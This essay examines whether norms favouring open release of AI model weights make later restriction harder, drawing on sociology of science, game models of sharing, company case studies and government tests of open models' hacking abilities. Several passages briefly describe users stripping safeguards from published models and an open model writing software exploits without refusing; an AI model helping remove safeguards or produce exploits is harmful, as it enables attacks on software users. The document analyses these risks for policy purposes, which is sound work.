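# How norms favouring open release of AI models affect later restriction

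## Open release and the lock-in claim

Open release is the practice of publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Many engineers, companies and governments treat this as the proper default. Some people who study the risks of AI worry that every release strengthens the expectation of another, until a developer or a government that wants to hold back a dangerous model finds it very hard to do so. This is the lock-in claim, where "lock-in" means that an earlier choice makes it difficult or impossible to change course later.

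### What a person gets by downloading a model

A language model consists of code and a very large set of numbers called weights. The code specifies how the model processes an input, and the weights determine the output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has at least two trillion weights, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

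Most of the expense of building an AI model goes into finding the right weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) put the computing cost of training a leading model at the time at $10 million to $100 million. The code that runs a finished model is easy enough for a chatbot to write. Someone who downloads the weights therefore gets the expensive part for free.

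Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner, so the developer can refuse requests, block users or retire the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five things that change once the weights are public. More people have access, because limits on who may download the weights are hard to enforce. Users can customise the model much more deeply, for instance by compressing it or fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). They can run it on their own machines, so a hospital need not send patient records to another company. The developer cannot, by default, see what they do with it, and cannot withdraw it. Large models still require expensive hardware and some skill, so not everyone can use these freedoms in practice.

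People who customise an open model can also change its safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. Seger and colleagues report that a user could remove the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a single line of code. Some developers of closed models also let customers fine-tune them, which can weaken safeguards too, but those developers can inspect the training examples first.

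The developer of a closed model can still withdraw it after release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. If it had released the weights openly, it could not have disabled the copies people had already downloaded.

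People often call any downloadable model "open source", but the term comes from software, where it has a stricter meaning. Anyone may use, study, modify and share open-source software without asking permission. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) classifies AI models by which of three components their developers publish: the training data, the weights, and the code that prepared the data and ran the training. Developers of closed models publish none of these, and developers of open-weight models publish only the weights. An open-source model in the strict sense comes with the weights, the code, and either the data or a detailed account of it. The difference matters a good deal to scientists. For example, researchers working with Olmo, an open-source model from the institute Ai2, inserted new information into its training data and watched the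 model memorise and forget it, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

*Beyond Release* (2025) notes a lack of consensus on what "open source" means in AI. Meta called Llama 2 open source, although Seger and colleagues point out that its licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using it commercially. Later restriction depends on whether the weights were released, because users who have them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards even without the training data.

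### Forms of restriction

A restriction is any rule that delays, conditions or forbids the publication of weights. Governments and developers have several kinds to choose from, and one further measure, aimed at users, belongs in the same debate. From mildest to strictest:

- Pre-release testing obliges a developer to check a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights. Anthropic wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.
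- A fixed delay holds the weights back for a set period. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a forum post, favours a process of fixed length before release, on the ground that an open-ended one could easily sink into red tape and lobbying.
- A capability threshold leaves weaker models alone and applies a different rule above some level of ability. China's draft export controls of October 2026 use rough stand-ins for ability. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists them: 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations of computing, two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards.
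- A ban on publishing forbids the release of a whole class of weights. *Thoughts on open source AI* calls this naive if taken literally, since it would still cover the weights of GPT-5 in the year 2100. The post prefers a conditional rule, under which a developer may publish once it has disclosed the threats its model would enable and society has prepared for them.
- A ban on using foreign models reaches past developers to users. It leaves publication abroad untouched and makes it unlawful for, say, an American company to run a Chinese model. In July 2026 The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relayed a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a ban on all of them.

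People who oppose one kind of restriction may accept another. Anthropic rejected a ban on open-weight models as a category in the same statement that asked for mandatory testing. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* opposes a wholesale ban on Chinese open models but argues for targeted enforcement. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* goes further both in promoting release and in restricting it. It would require American laboratories that accept a certain legal protection to publish capable models on a predictable schedule, but only after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

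Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the best-known recent defence of openness, is an open letter that Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and many smaller companies also signed. The signatories reject prohibition and warn against "premature restrictions". They praise rigorous evaluation and do not object to testing before release, though their wish for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" is hard to reconcile with any rule that acts before harm occurs. The long list of signatories is good evidence that these companies oppose a ban, but weak evidence that they would resist a testing requirement.

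### Norms, interests and habits

Whether openness locks itself in depends partly on what sustains it. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) describes a social norm as behaviour that a group approves of and enforces through informal sanctions, with praise and status for those who conform and ridicule or ostracism for those who do not. People conform conditionally, because they believe that others do and that others think everyone should. The norm of open release is the shared expectation that developers will publish weights unless they have a strong reason not to.

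A habit doesn't depend on other people's expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everybody does, but not because the neighbours expect it. An interest differs from both a norm and a habit. A company that sells cloud computing profits when customers rent its machines to run open models, and it would profit just as much if nobody admired openness. The Decoder remarked that most of the big technology companies behind the July letter have business interests of this sort.

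The three can look identical from outside, since the weights appear online in each case, but they lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. A developer that stops publishing as soon as it stops being profitable was acting out of self-interest, while one that continues at a loss because its engineers or peers would otherwise think badly of it is following the norm.

Norms and interests will be harder to separate in real cases, because norms often work through interests. Seger and colleagues write that many AI researchers deeply value open-sourcing, both professionally and personally, and bring this value from software and academic science. A laboratory that closes its models may find such people harder to hire, and its managers will then treat this as a business problem. Some of these researchers may not be following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. She uses "moral" for rules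 that people keep whatever others do, and an engineer who held openness in that way would keep publishing even after every rival had stopped.

Research on norms gives no general reason to expect that a norm of open release would be permanent or easy to reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that harmful and inefficient norms can survive for a long time, and that nobody can amend a norm as a legislature amends a law. It also notes that norms sometimes collapse abruptly, as the acceptance of smoking in public did. Bicchieri regards many learned norms as default rules, which people apply without much thought until conforming becomes too burdensome. A norm of open release might collapse abruptly too, after a disaster. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, which is sympathetic to open models, warns that a single major misuse could end openness altogether.

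### Bostrom's statement of the claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first stated the claim clearly in a short passage headed "Committing to sharing" in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He suggested that openness in the near term could create "some kind of lock-in" that makes developers more likely to give away more advanced AI too. This might happen because a cultural norm of openness becomes established, or because particular developers make commitments that they cannot easily back out of later.

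Lock-in mattered to Bostrom because he thought openness would intensify competition. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data separate them, and the race to build very advanced AI becomes close. The leader then cannot pause without risking its lead. He imagined a team that has a working system but needs six more months to build and test a way to control it. If rivals are just behind, one that skips this work may overtake the team. Lock-in would keep today's openness in place during this final stage, when he expected it to do the most damage.

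Bostrom also saw a benefit in lock-in. Developers who expect to share fully in the gains from advanced AI, even if someone else builds it first, have less reason to put speed before safety and should find it easier to cooperate. But this benefit depends on openness being hard to reverse. Later in the paper, Bostrom observed that a policy of openness is not a credible promise to share if the developer can reverse it. A laboratory that keeps the option of closing later, which he thought might be sensible, therefore gives up much of the reassurance that openness was supposed to provide.

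Two cautions apply to using the passage today. Bostrom presented lock-in only as a possibility, gave no example of it and did not explain how a norm becomes established. He also used "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, since few people in 2016 were arguing about weights. Extending his worry to weights is natural and in one respect strengthens it, because downloading weights spares a rival the expense of training a model from a published algorithm. But the published model may not be the developer's best, so the rival may still be behind.

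Others have since applied the claim directly to model weights. In the forum discussion *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, one participant plays down the harm from the models then available but worries that a generic "yay open-source" mood could make it harder to stop releasing them later. The proposed remedy is for any developer that publishes weights near the frontier (the most capable models of the time) to say publicly that it will stop at some point and give clear criteria for when.

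### Three parts that evidence can test

The lock-in claim, as stated, is too vague to confirm or refute because it combines at least three separate claims, any one of which could be true while the others are false.

One version of the lock-in claim is that the norm binds developers. Evidence for this would be a developer that published a model despite having good reason to withhold it, or that withheld one and lost standing among its peers. The early signs are unfavourable to Bostrom's second route. In 2016 he singled out OpenAI as a venture with openness "built into its brand identity". GPT-OSS, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, was the company's first open language model in half a decade, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). OpenAI's brand did not hold it to open release, though a brand is a weak form of commitment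 and leaving it behind may have harmed the company.

A second version of the lock-in claim is that the norm binds governments. In August 2026, *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* noted that Beijing already had the regulatory power to limit open releases but had not used it, and suggested that officials were not worried enough. Respect for a norm would have produced the same inaction, so the absence of a rule proves little. The draft export controls that followed in October are more informative, because they show a government moving towards restriction in the country that supplies most of the world's leading open models. The Straits Times reports that the draft exempts open-source technology and research already in the public domain, and provides streamlined procedures such as automatic licensing for exports that involve open-source AI. The test has to establish whether the norm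 or China's commercial interest explains this leniency.

One plausible argument is that neither developers nor governments will feel bound by the norm when restriction matters. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that open release probably becomes harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. Its guess is that large companies and governments are unlikely to want to keep publishing weights at that level. If so, they would abandon the norm of their own accord. The post notes that this guess could be wrong if a developer underestimates what its model can do or still has a commercial motive to publish.

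The remaining part of the lock-in claim is that a period of open release lowers what a restriction can achieve, even when a government has the will to impose it. Nobody can recall published weights, but that is true under any norm. The norm can influence how many capable models are already in circulation when a rule takes effect, and how many developers in other countries would keep publishing. Past releases weaken the rule if its threshold is below the best model already released, because it then comes too late for the existing copies of that model. A higher threshold avoids this problem, although developers outside the rule's reach may still release models that cross it.

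## Why developers share their models, and when they stop

Many AI researchers learned to value openness from academic science and open-source software, where sharing is considered a duty. But developers also benefit from sharing, and whether openness can make itself hard to reverse depends on whether they keep publishing out of duty or for the benefits.

### Science and software

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) called scientists' duty to share their findings "communism", meaning only that discoveries belong to the whole scientific community. A scientist who makes a discovery keeps no rights over it except recognition. Merton inferred this norm partly from how people react to secrecy. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, gained nothing by keeping important discoveries to himself, but the novelist Aldous Huxley still felt that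 such a man was "selfish and anti-social".

Scientists endorse the norm more consistently than they follow it. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002) reported on a survey of 1,820 university geneticists, of whom 91% agreed that scientists should share their results freely with all their peers. But 51% also agreed that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their claim to have been first, and about 30% had withheld results from other academics at least once in the previous three years. Most did so to protect their own or their students' chances of publishing. They had some reason to worry, since 35% of the geneticists who had shared early said someone had scooped them, though 52% said early sharing had led to collaborations and new publications.

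Support looks weaker in a more recent survey. Brooker and Allum (2024), in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, analysed answers from 39,699 researchers, most of them in Europe, and found only a "small majority" committed to sharing new findings openly with colleagues. The two surveys used different questions and sampled different people, so they do not establish that support has fallen. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* summarises a British survey with similarly mixed results, in which academics supported the norm but also leaned towards secrecy.

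Companies that do research have never had the same norm of sharing. Nautilus points out that they draw freely on academic discoveries but keep their own findings private. Bright and Heesen, in *To Be Scientific Is To Be Communist*, tentatively propose that the sharing norm is what separates science from commercial research. AI companies have hired many people from universities, where sharing is the rule, to do work that most industries would keep secret.

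Open-source developers added the custom of giving away a finished product, which is closer to publishing weights than publishing a scientific paper is. Bostrom listed several selfish reasons for doing this. Volunteer programmers demonstrate their skill, which can raise their pay, and a company may give software away to sell consulting and technical support. He thought many AI researchers also wanted to show their skill, especially the most capable young ones, who have the most to gain from a reputation. This gives laboratories that hope to hire them a reason to let them publish. But a paper or conference talk shows a researcher's skill about as well as downloadable weights do, so a laboratory can stop releasing weights and still offer its researchers most of what they want.

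### Two explanations of sharing

The philosophers Michael Strevens and Remco Heesen have built mathematical models of the sharing norm in science. Both assume that scientists want credit and that whoever publishes a discovery first gets all the credit for it. They disagree about whether such scientists would share without pressure from others.

Strevens models a race in which each team has a certain probability of eventually making the discovery and, if its rival would also succeed, a certain probability of making it first. Sharing information raises every team's probability of success. Strevens shows that it doesn't change the odds of coming first if it speeds up all the teams equally.

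Suppose two evenly matched teams each have a 60% chance of success on their own. Each then has a 42% chance of winning the credit, and there is a 16% chance that neither succeeds. If pooling their results raises each team's chance of success to 80%, each team's chance of winning the credit rises to 48%, and the chance that neither succeeds falls to 4%.

Both teams gain from this exchange, but each would do better if the other shared and it did not, so each has a reason to withhold, and both end up worse off when they do. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, describes Strevens's problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Strevens's answer is that the norm of sharing serves as a social contract, an agreement that all scientists would be willing to sign. On this account, sharing depends on what people expect of one another, which makes it a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

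Such a contract appeals less to a team that would give more help than it received. A leading AI developer that shared everything would probably lower its chance of finishing first. It would risk much less by sharing safety research, which can help everyone avoid accidents without much effect on who has the best model.

Heesen thinks scientists often need no contract to share their results, because they can publish a large project in stages. Publishing a finished stage earns a team credit at once but lets its rivals start on the next stage. If the team hides the result instead, it gets a head start but risks losing the credit to someone else who completes the same stage and publishes it. The physicists Schawlow and Townes, for example, published the theoretical idea for the laser and seem to have lost the race to build one partly because their paper spurred on other teams.

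In Heesen's model, the stages come in a fixed order and the time a team needs for each one follows an exponential distribution, so a team's chance of finishing tomorrow does not depend on how long it has been working. Let c<sub>j</sub> be the credit for stage j, and λ<sub>ij</sub> the speed at which team i works on it. Heesen's condition is that c<sub>j</sub>λ<sub>ij</sub> ≥ c<sub>k</sub>λ<sub>ik</sub> for every team and every stage k that comes after stage j. This means that the credit for a stage, relative to its difficulty, must be at least as high as for any later stage.

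When the condition holds, teams that care only about credit will publish every stage as soon as they finish it, and no other pattern of behaviour is stable. Heesen proves that teams need not work this out in advance, because they will learn to share if they occasionally try the other strategy and keep whichever earned more credit. He supports this with some history. Scientists were already competing for priority in 1610, when Galileo announced an observation of Saturn in an anagram to establish his claim without helping his rivals. The norm of open communication took hold only around 1665, with the first scientific journals.

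These accounts have different implications for lock-in. If Strevens is right that other people's expectations sustain sharing, it might continue for a while after the rewards stopped favouring it, whereas Heesen's account implies that it would end then.

### A race in two stages

A simplified version of Heesen's game shows when the rewards no longer favour publishing. Two equally fast teams are working on a project with two equally hard stages, worth c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> in credit. One team has just finished stage one and must decide whether to publish.

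If the team publishes, it receives c<sub>1</sub> immediately. Both teams then begin stage two together, and each has an even chance of finishing first, so the team that published can expect c<sub>1</sub> + ½c<sub>2</sub>.

If a team hides its stage-one result, it begins stage two while its rival is still on stage one. Half of the time it finishes stage two before the rival finishes stage one, and collects c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>. The other half of the time the rival completes stage one first, publishes its result and takes c<sub>1</sub>. The two teams then race for stage two on equal terms, so the team that hid its result can expect ½c<sub>2</sub>. On average, hiding the result earns ½c<sub>1</sub> + ¾c<sub>2</sub>.

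Publishing therefore wins if c<sub>1</sub> + ½c<sub>2</sub> is greater than ½c<sub>1</sub> + ¾c<sub>2</sub>, which simplifies to c<sub>1</sub> > ½c<sub>2</sub>. The first stage has to carry more than a third of the total credit. With 100 points to share out, the expected credit is:

| Credit for stage one | Credit for stage two | If the team publishes | If the team hides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
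| 50 | 50 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 70 |

Secrecy becomes more attractive if the second stage is quicker than the first, because a team that hides its result is then more likely to finish before its rival catches up. If stage two takes a third as long as stage one, the first stage has to earn more than three fifths of the credit for teams to share. In Heesen's example with these speeds, the two stages earn equal credit, and both teams keep their results secret.

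For an AI developer, the first stage is roughly training the model and the second is selling access to it. A developer that publishes its weights can expect a better reputation, new recruits and improvements made by outsiders. These were most of the rewards for developing a language model until customers began to pay for access. Most of the reward then came from the second stage, and putting a finished model on sale takes much less time than training one. The game predicts that developers will respond by closing their models, even if they value openness as much as before.

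It also predicts that developers who are behind will have more reason to publish than those who are ahead. In another of Heesen's examples, which does satisfy his condition, one team works three times as fast as the other. The faster team would lose about 3% of its expected credit by hiding its results from a rival that shares, while the slower team would lose about 28%.

Heesen's game applies only loosely to AI. The credit in the game is a fixed sum, while open models may enlarge the whole market. Publishing weights can also lose a developer paying customers, a risk scientists don't face when they publish a finding. Still, the game and the norm lead to different expectations. If the norm is strong, developers should lose staff, reputation or users when they stop releasing weights. Developers guided by business interests should instead stop when their models start to sell and resume when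 they fall behind.

### OpenAI

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). It published the code and weights of GPT-1, its first language model. It first held back a model in February 2019, when it released only a small version of GPT-2 out of concern that people might use the full model for influence campaigns and other harm. It released larger versions in stages until November.

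Many researchers objected, and some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to win publicity. Two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained a replica and published it in August, before OpenAI had released the full model. The criticism is good evidence that a norm existed, since people don't usually complain when a company declines to give away its product. Despite the criticism, OpenAI kept its weights closed and its training procedures secret from GPT-3 onwards.

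Björkegren reports that some observers noticed that OpenAI became secretive when its models became economically useful. This timing fits the two-stage race, but OpenAI's stated worry about misuse would have led to the same behaviour, so the timing doesn't show which motive it had.

Closing its models does not seem to have hurt OpenAI much. ChatGPT, a closed service, became the best-known AI product in the world. The most prominent group of staff to leave, in 2020 and 2021, are unlikely to have left in protest at secrecy, because they founded Anthropic, which has kept its Claude models closed. Critics have mocked OpenAI's name since it stopped releasing its models openly, but the damage to its reputation has been bearable.

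OpenAI released open weights again in August 2025 with gpt-oss, after testing how dangerous a hostile user could make it. By then Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had won over many developers who wanted a downloadable model. OpenAI launched GPT-5, its much stronger flagship, in the same week and kept it closed. Gpt-oss competed mainly with other companies' free models, so OpenAI gave up little revenue by publishing it. If OpenAI had been returning to a norm it had broken, it would have had more reason to release a valuable model.

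### Meta

Meta became the leading advocate of open weights partly by accident. In February 2023 it announced a language model called Llama and offered the weights to approved researchers and officials. A week later someone leaked them to the public. According to Björkegren, Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down, but in July it published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download. By 2024 it was reporting nearly 350 million downloads of Llama models.

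Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the case for this policy in an open letter in July 2024. He argued, among other things, that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue. In terms of the two-stage race, the second stage was worth little to Meta. A year later, as the company spent heavily to catch up with the leading laboratories, Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

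In April 2026 Meta launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, a score of 57 on an index that combines nine tests of economically useful work. This was three points below the best open model of the time. Meta still signed the July 2026 letter against restrictions on open models, defending the freedom to publish weights while deciding for itself when to do so.

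Meta may have lost some staff because of the change. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and a prominent advocate of openness, left at the end of 2025, but he had long argued that language models were a dead end, which was reason enough to leave a company investing so much in them. Meta had also recruited a large group of researchers from closed laboratories with extraordinary pay, and they presumably didn't care very much about working in the open. People who already used Llama kept the models they had but could no longer count on a successor of the same standard.

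### Alibaba

The Chinese company Alibaba never closed all of its models. From January 2025 it sold access to its largest models, the Max line, and published the weights of smaller ones. It did the same with Qwen 3.6 in 2026, when it withheld the weights of Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus and released two less capable versions. The education company DeepLearning.AI, in its article *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, interprets these decisions as a shift in priority from wide adoption to revenue, and notes that Alibaba also began to charge for its coding tool. The shift came after changes in the Qwen team's leadership, so the closures did not obviously drive the earlier leaders out, though those leaders may have expected them.

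While Alibaba kept its best models closed, two of its Chinese rivals, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, took turns having the best open model. In July 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, the largest and strongest open-weight model so far. Within days, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to open it. It published the weights in August, the first time it had done so for a Max model. Chinese state policy cannot explain the timing of Alibaba's release, because it favoured open release throughout.

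A commercial motive is easier to find. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggested that Alibaba was probably trying, in part, to disrupt Kimi K3's momentum. Moonshot had also promised open weights, but at first it offered K3 only through its own services, which turned public interest into paying customers. Moonshot had reached $300 million in annual recurring revenue and was preparing to go public. A comparable free model from Alibaba threatened that plan.

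Alibaba held back some features and limited commercial use. The downloadable Qwen3.8-Max works only with text, while the paid service also accepts images and video and handles much longer documents. A company that earns more than $50 million a year from hosting the model, or from a coding assistant built on it, needs a separate licence.

Alibaba lost its lead among open models because of the closed period. It presumably lost some users too, though nobody has published a count. The damage to its reputation seems slight. DeepLearning.AI wrote that it was "saddened" by the closed weights but pleased that the smaller models remained open.

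Heesen proposed testing whether sharing rests on a social contract or on individual credit by looking at who complains when a scientist is secretive. Under a social contract, the scientist's direct competitors should complain the loudest, because they have been treated unfairly. If scientists share for credit, competitors gain from the secrecy, and the complaints should come from people in neighbouring fields who would have used the results. In Alibaba's case, competitors gained, and the regret came from a company that teaches people to build things with models. One article is weak evidence, but it supports Heesen's view that sharing rests on individual credit.

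### Norm or business model

Two releases late in 2026 also have plausible commercial explanations. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, according to The Rundown AI, Ergo completed 65% of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85%. Amazon had little to lose by giving away a model that was well short of the best, and its cloud business profits from open models. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Mistral has released open models since 2023, so a commitment to openness is more believable in its case, but it has also kept some models closed.

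The norm probably has some influence. Companies that close their best models tend to justify the decision publicly, often on grounds of safety, and many still publish smaller ones. Merton noticed something similar about universalism, the rule that scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it. Even people whose culture rejected the rule paid lip service to it in science. A norm of this strength can affect how developers talk and what they do with their second-best models without determining what they do with their best. Closed laboratories may also lose more job candidates than outsiders can see, because companies do not report how many people turn down jobs over closed models.

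None of the three reversals supports the idea that the norm would force a leading developer to publish a model it wanted to keep private. OpenAI and Meta both closed their flagships and have not had to reopen them. Alibaba did reopen, under pressure from competitors that were winning users with free models. A company that stops publishing on its own can lose users this way even if nobody thinks openness is a duty. A restriction that covered Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai would relieve this pressure, because none of them could win users from the others by publishing. If it covered only one of the three, that company alone would bear any loss of users.

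## What a restriction can reach once weights are public

OpenAI and Meta could keep their newest models closed, but people who had already downloaded GPT-2 or Llama kept their copies. A government that restricts open release faces the same limit. The effect of its restriction depends on how capable the published models already are and whether developers in other countries keep publishing.

### What publication makes permanent

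*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer permanently gives up control over a model when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy the files, pass them on and run them in private.

A later ban would still have some effect on published models. Websites that host the weights would probably remove them, and most companies would stop using them. But criminals would have little reason to delete their copies, and people who wanted a new copy could probably find one. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* concludes that withdrawing a model after its release would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online.

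Users can often remove a published model's safeguards, as AISI notes, and even intact safeguards may have gaps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it varied only the wording of requests and did not alter the weights.

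The developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness for all its users at once, but Z.ai can only publish a better version, which people who want the weakness will ignore.

People also keep discovering what a model can do after it is published, because its performance depends partly on the instructions, tools and computing time they give it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests when it wasn't given a short prompt from Z.ai that mainly told it how to set out its answers. AISI thinks its own tests slightly understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to draw out their abilities.

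Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported a more worrying example in October 2026 in *Open-weight models*, its running list of findings. It found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) was already discussing GLM-5.3 as an open model in August, so Epoch AI's report came at least two months too late to affect the release. Browser makers can send out fixes faster, but nobody can remove this ability from existing copies of the model.

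The cost of hardware keeps some people from using the largest models. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3. But this barrier falls over time. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the best models within a year.

A restriction on publishing can therefore apply only to models whose weights are still private, and developers may leave little time between announcing a model and releasing it. OpenAI took 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish the full version. Moonshot took eleven days with Kimi K3, while Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published Llama 3.1, R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced them. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities and published a preliminary assessment on 23 July 2026, four days before its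 weights came out, but neither institute had any authority over a Chinese company.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models give some idea of what open models will soon be able to do. Governments can use the lag between them to make rules, and defenders can use it to prepare. Researchers measure the lag by taking an open model's test score and finding when a closed model first matched it.

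*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the gap grew because no better open model came out between those dates. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

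Other testers have found larger gaps. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in the spring, and Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months in a test that asks models to interpret photographs of furniture assembly. The main measurements from 2026 are:

| Month | Tester | Ability | Open model | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | CAISI | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
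| May | Epoch AI | Overall | Average of the leading models since January | 4 |
| July | CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| July | CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| July | AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
| September | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | Leading open models | 7 |
| October | Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| December | Raschka | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On tests that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro seemed only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public. V4 Pro came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics problems. On an unpublished test of translating programs into another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

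Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models in general. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compared public with private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. However, people who run private tests often pay another company to host the open model, and poor hosting can lower its score. CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights on its own servers. Raschka mentions that the measured gap may also be too small, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

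It is unclear whether the gap is closing. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the overall gap was about three months in October 2025 and had widened slightly by May 2026. In hacking, AISI found that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI later used different tests and found a hacking gap of 6–7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

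A gap of a few months between models can also mean a large difference in what an attacker could do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With the same computing budget, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. The best closed models gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in about 20 of 41 separate exploit-writing tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

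AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If the recent figures hold, a government that first sees a dangerous ability in a closed model has three to eight months before an open model has it too. Few legislatures can pass a law that quickly, but executive agencies can act in that time, as the US Commerce Department showed when it told Anthropic to get an export licence.

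### What waiting is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why irreversibility favours testing before release, and why foreign competition can cancel the advantage of testing first. Suppose publishing a model would bring society a benefit of 1 a month for 24 months, but there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it causes a loss of 600.

Releasing the model now brings 24 in benefits and an expected loss of 30 (5% of 600), for a net value of −6.

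The developer could instead test the model for six months and publish it only if it is safe. Eighteen months of benefits remain, and the developer has a 95% chance of receiving them, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 18 = 17.1. The gain from waiting is 17.1 − (−6) = 23.1. Waiting would still be better if the chance of danger were only about 1%, because the developer gives up just six months of modest benefits.

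The developer of a closed model has less need to wait for test results. It can offer the model to customers straight away and shut down the service if the tests turn out badly, though that may be too late to prevent harm.

The example assumes a perfect test, but no real test will be perfect, since people keep discovering new abilities in models after release. If the test caught only half of all dangerous models, the value of waiting would fall from 17.1 to about 2.6, though waiting would still be better than releasing at once.

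Now suppose there is an 80% chance that a foreign developer will publish a comparable model anyway. If it does, the world gets the same benefits and the same danger whatever the first developer decides, so waiting achieves nothing. Waiting helps only in the other 20% of cases, and the gain falls to 0.2 × 23.1, or about 4.6. A restriction that cost 5 to administer, or that drove away customers worth 5, would then do more harm than good:

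| Chance of a comparable foreign model | Gain from waiting | Gain if the restriction costs 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.1 | 18.1 |
| 50% | 11.6 | 6.6 |
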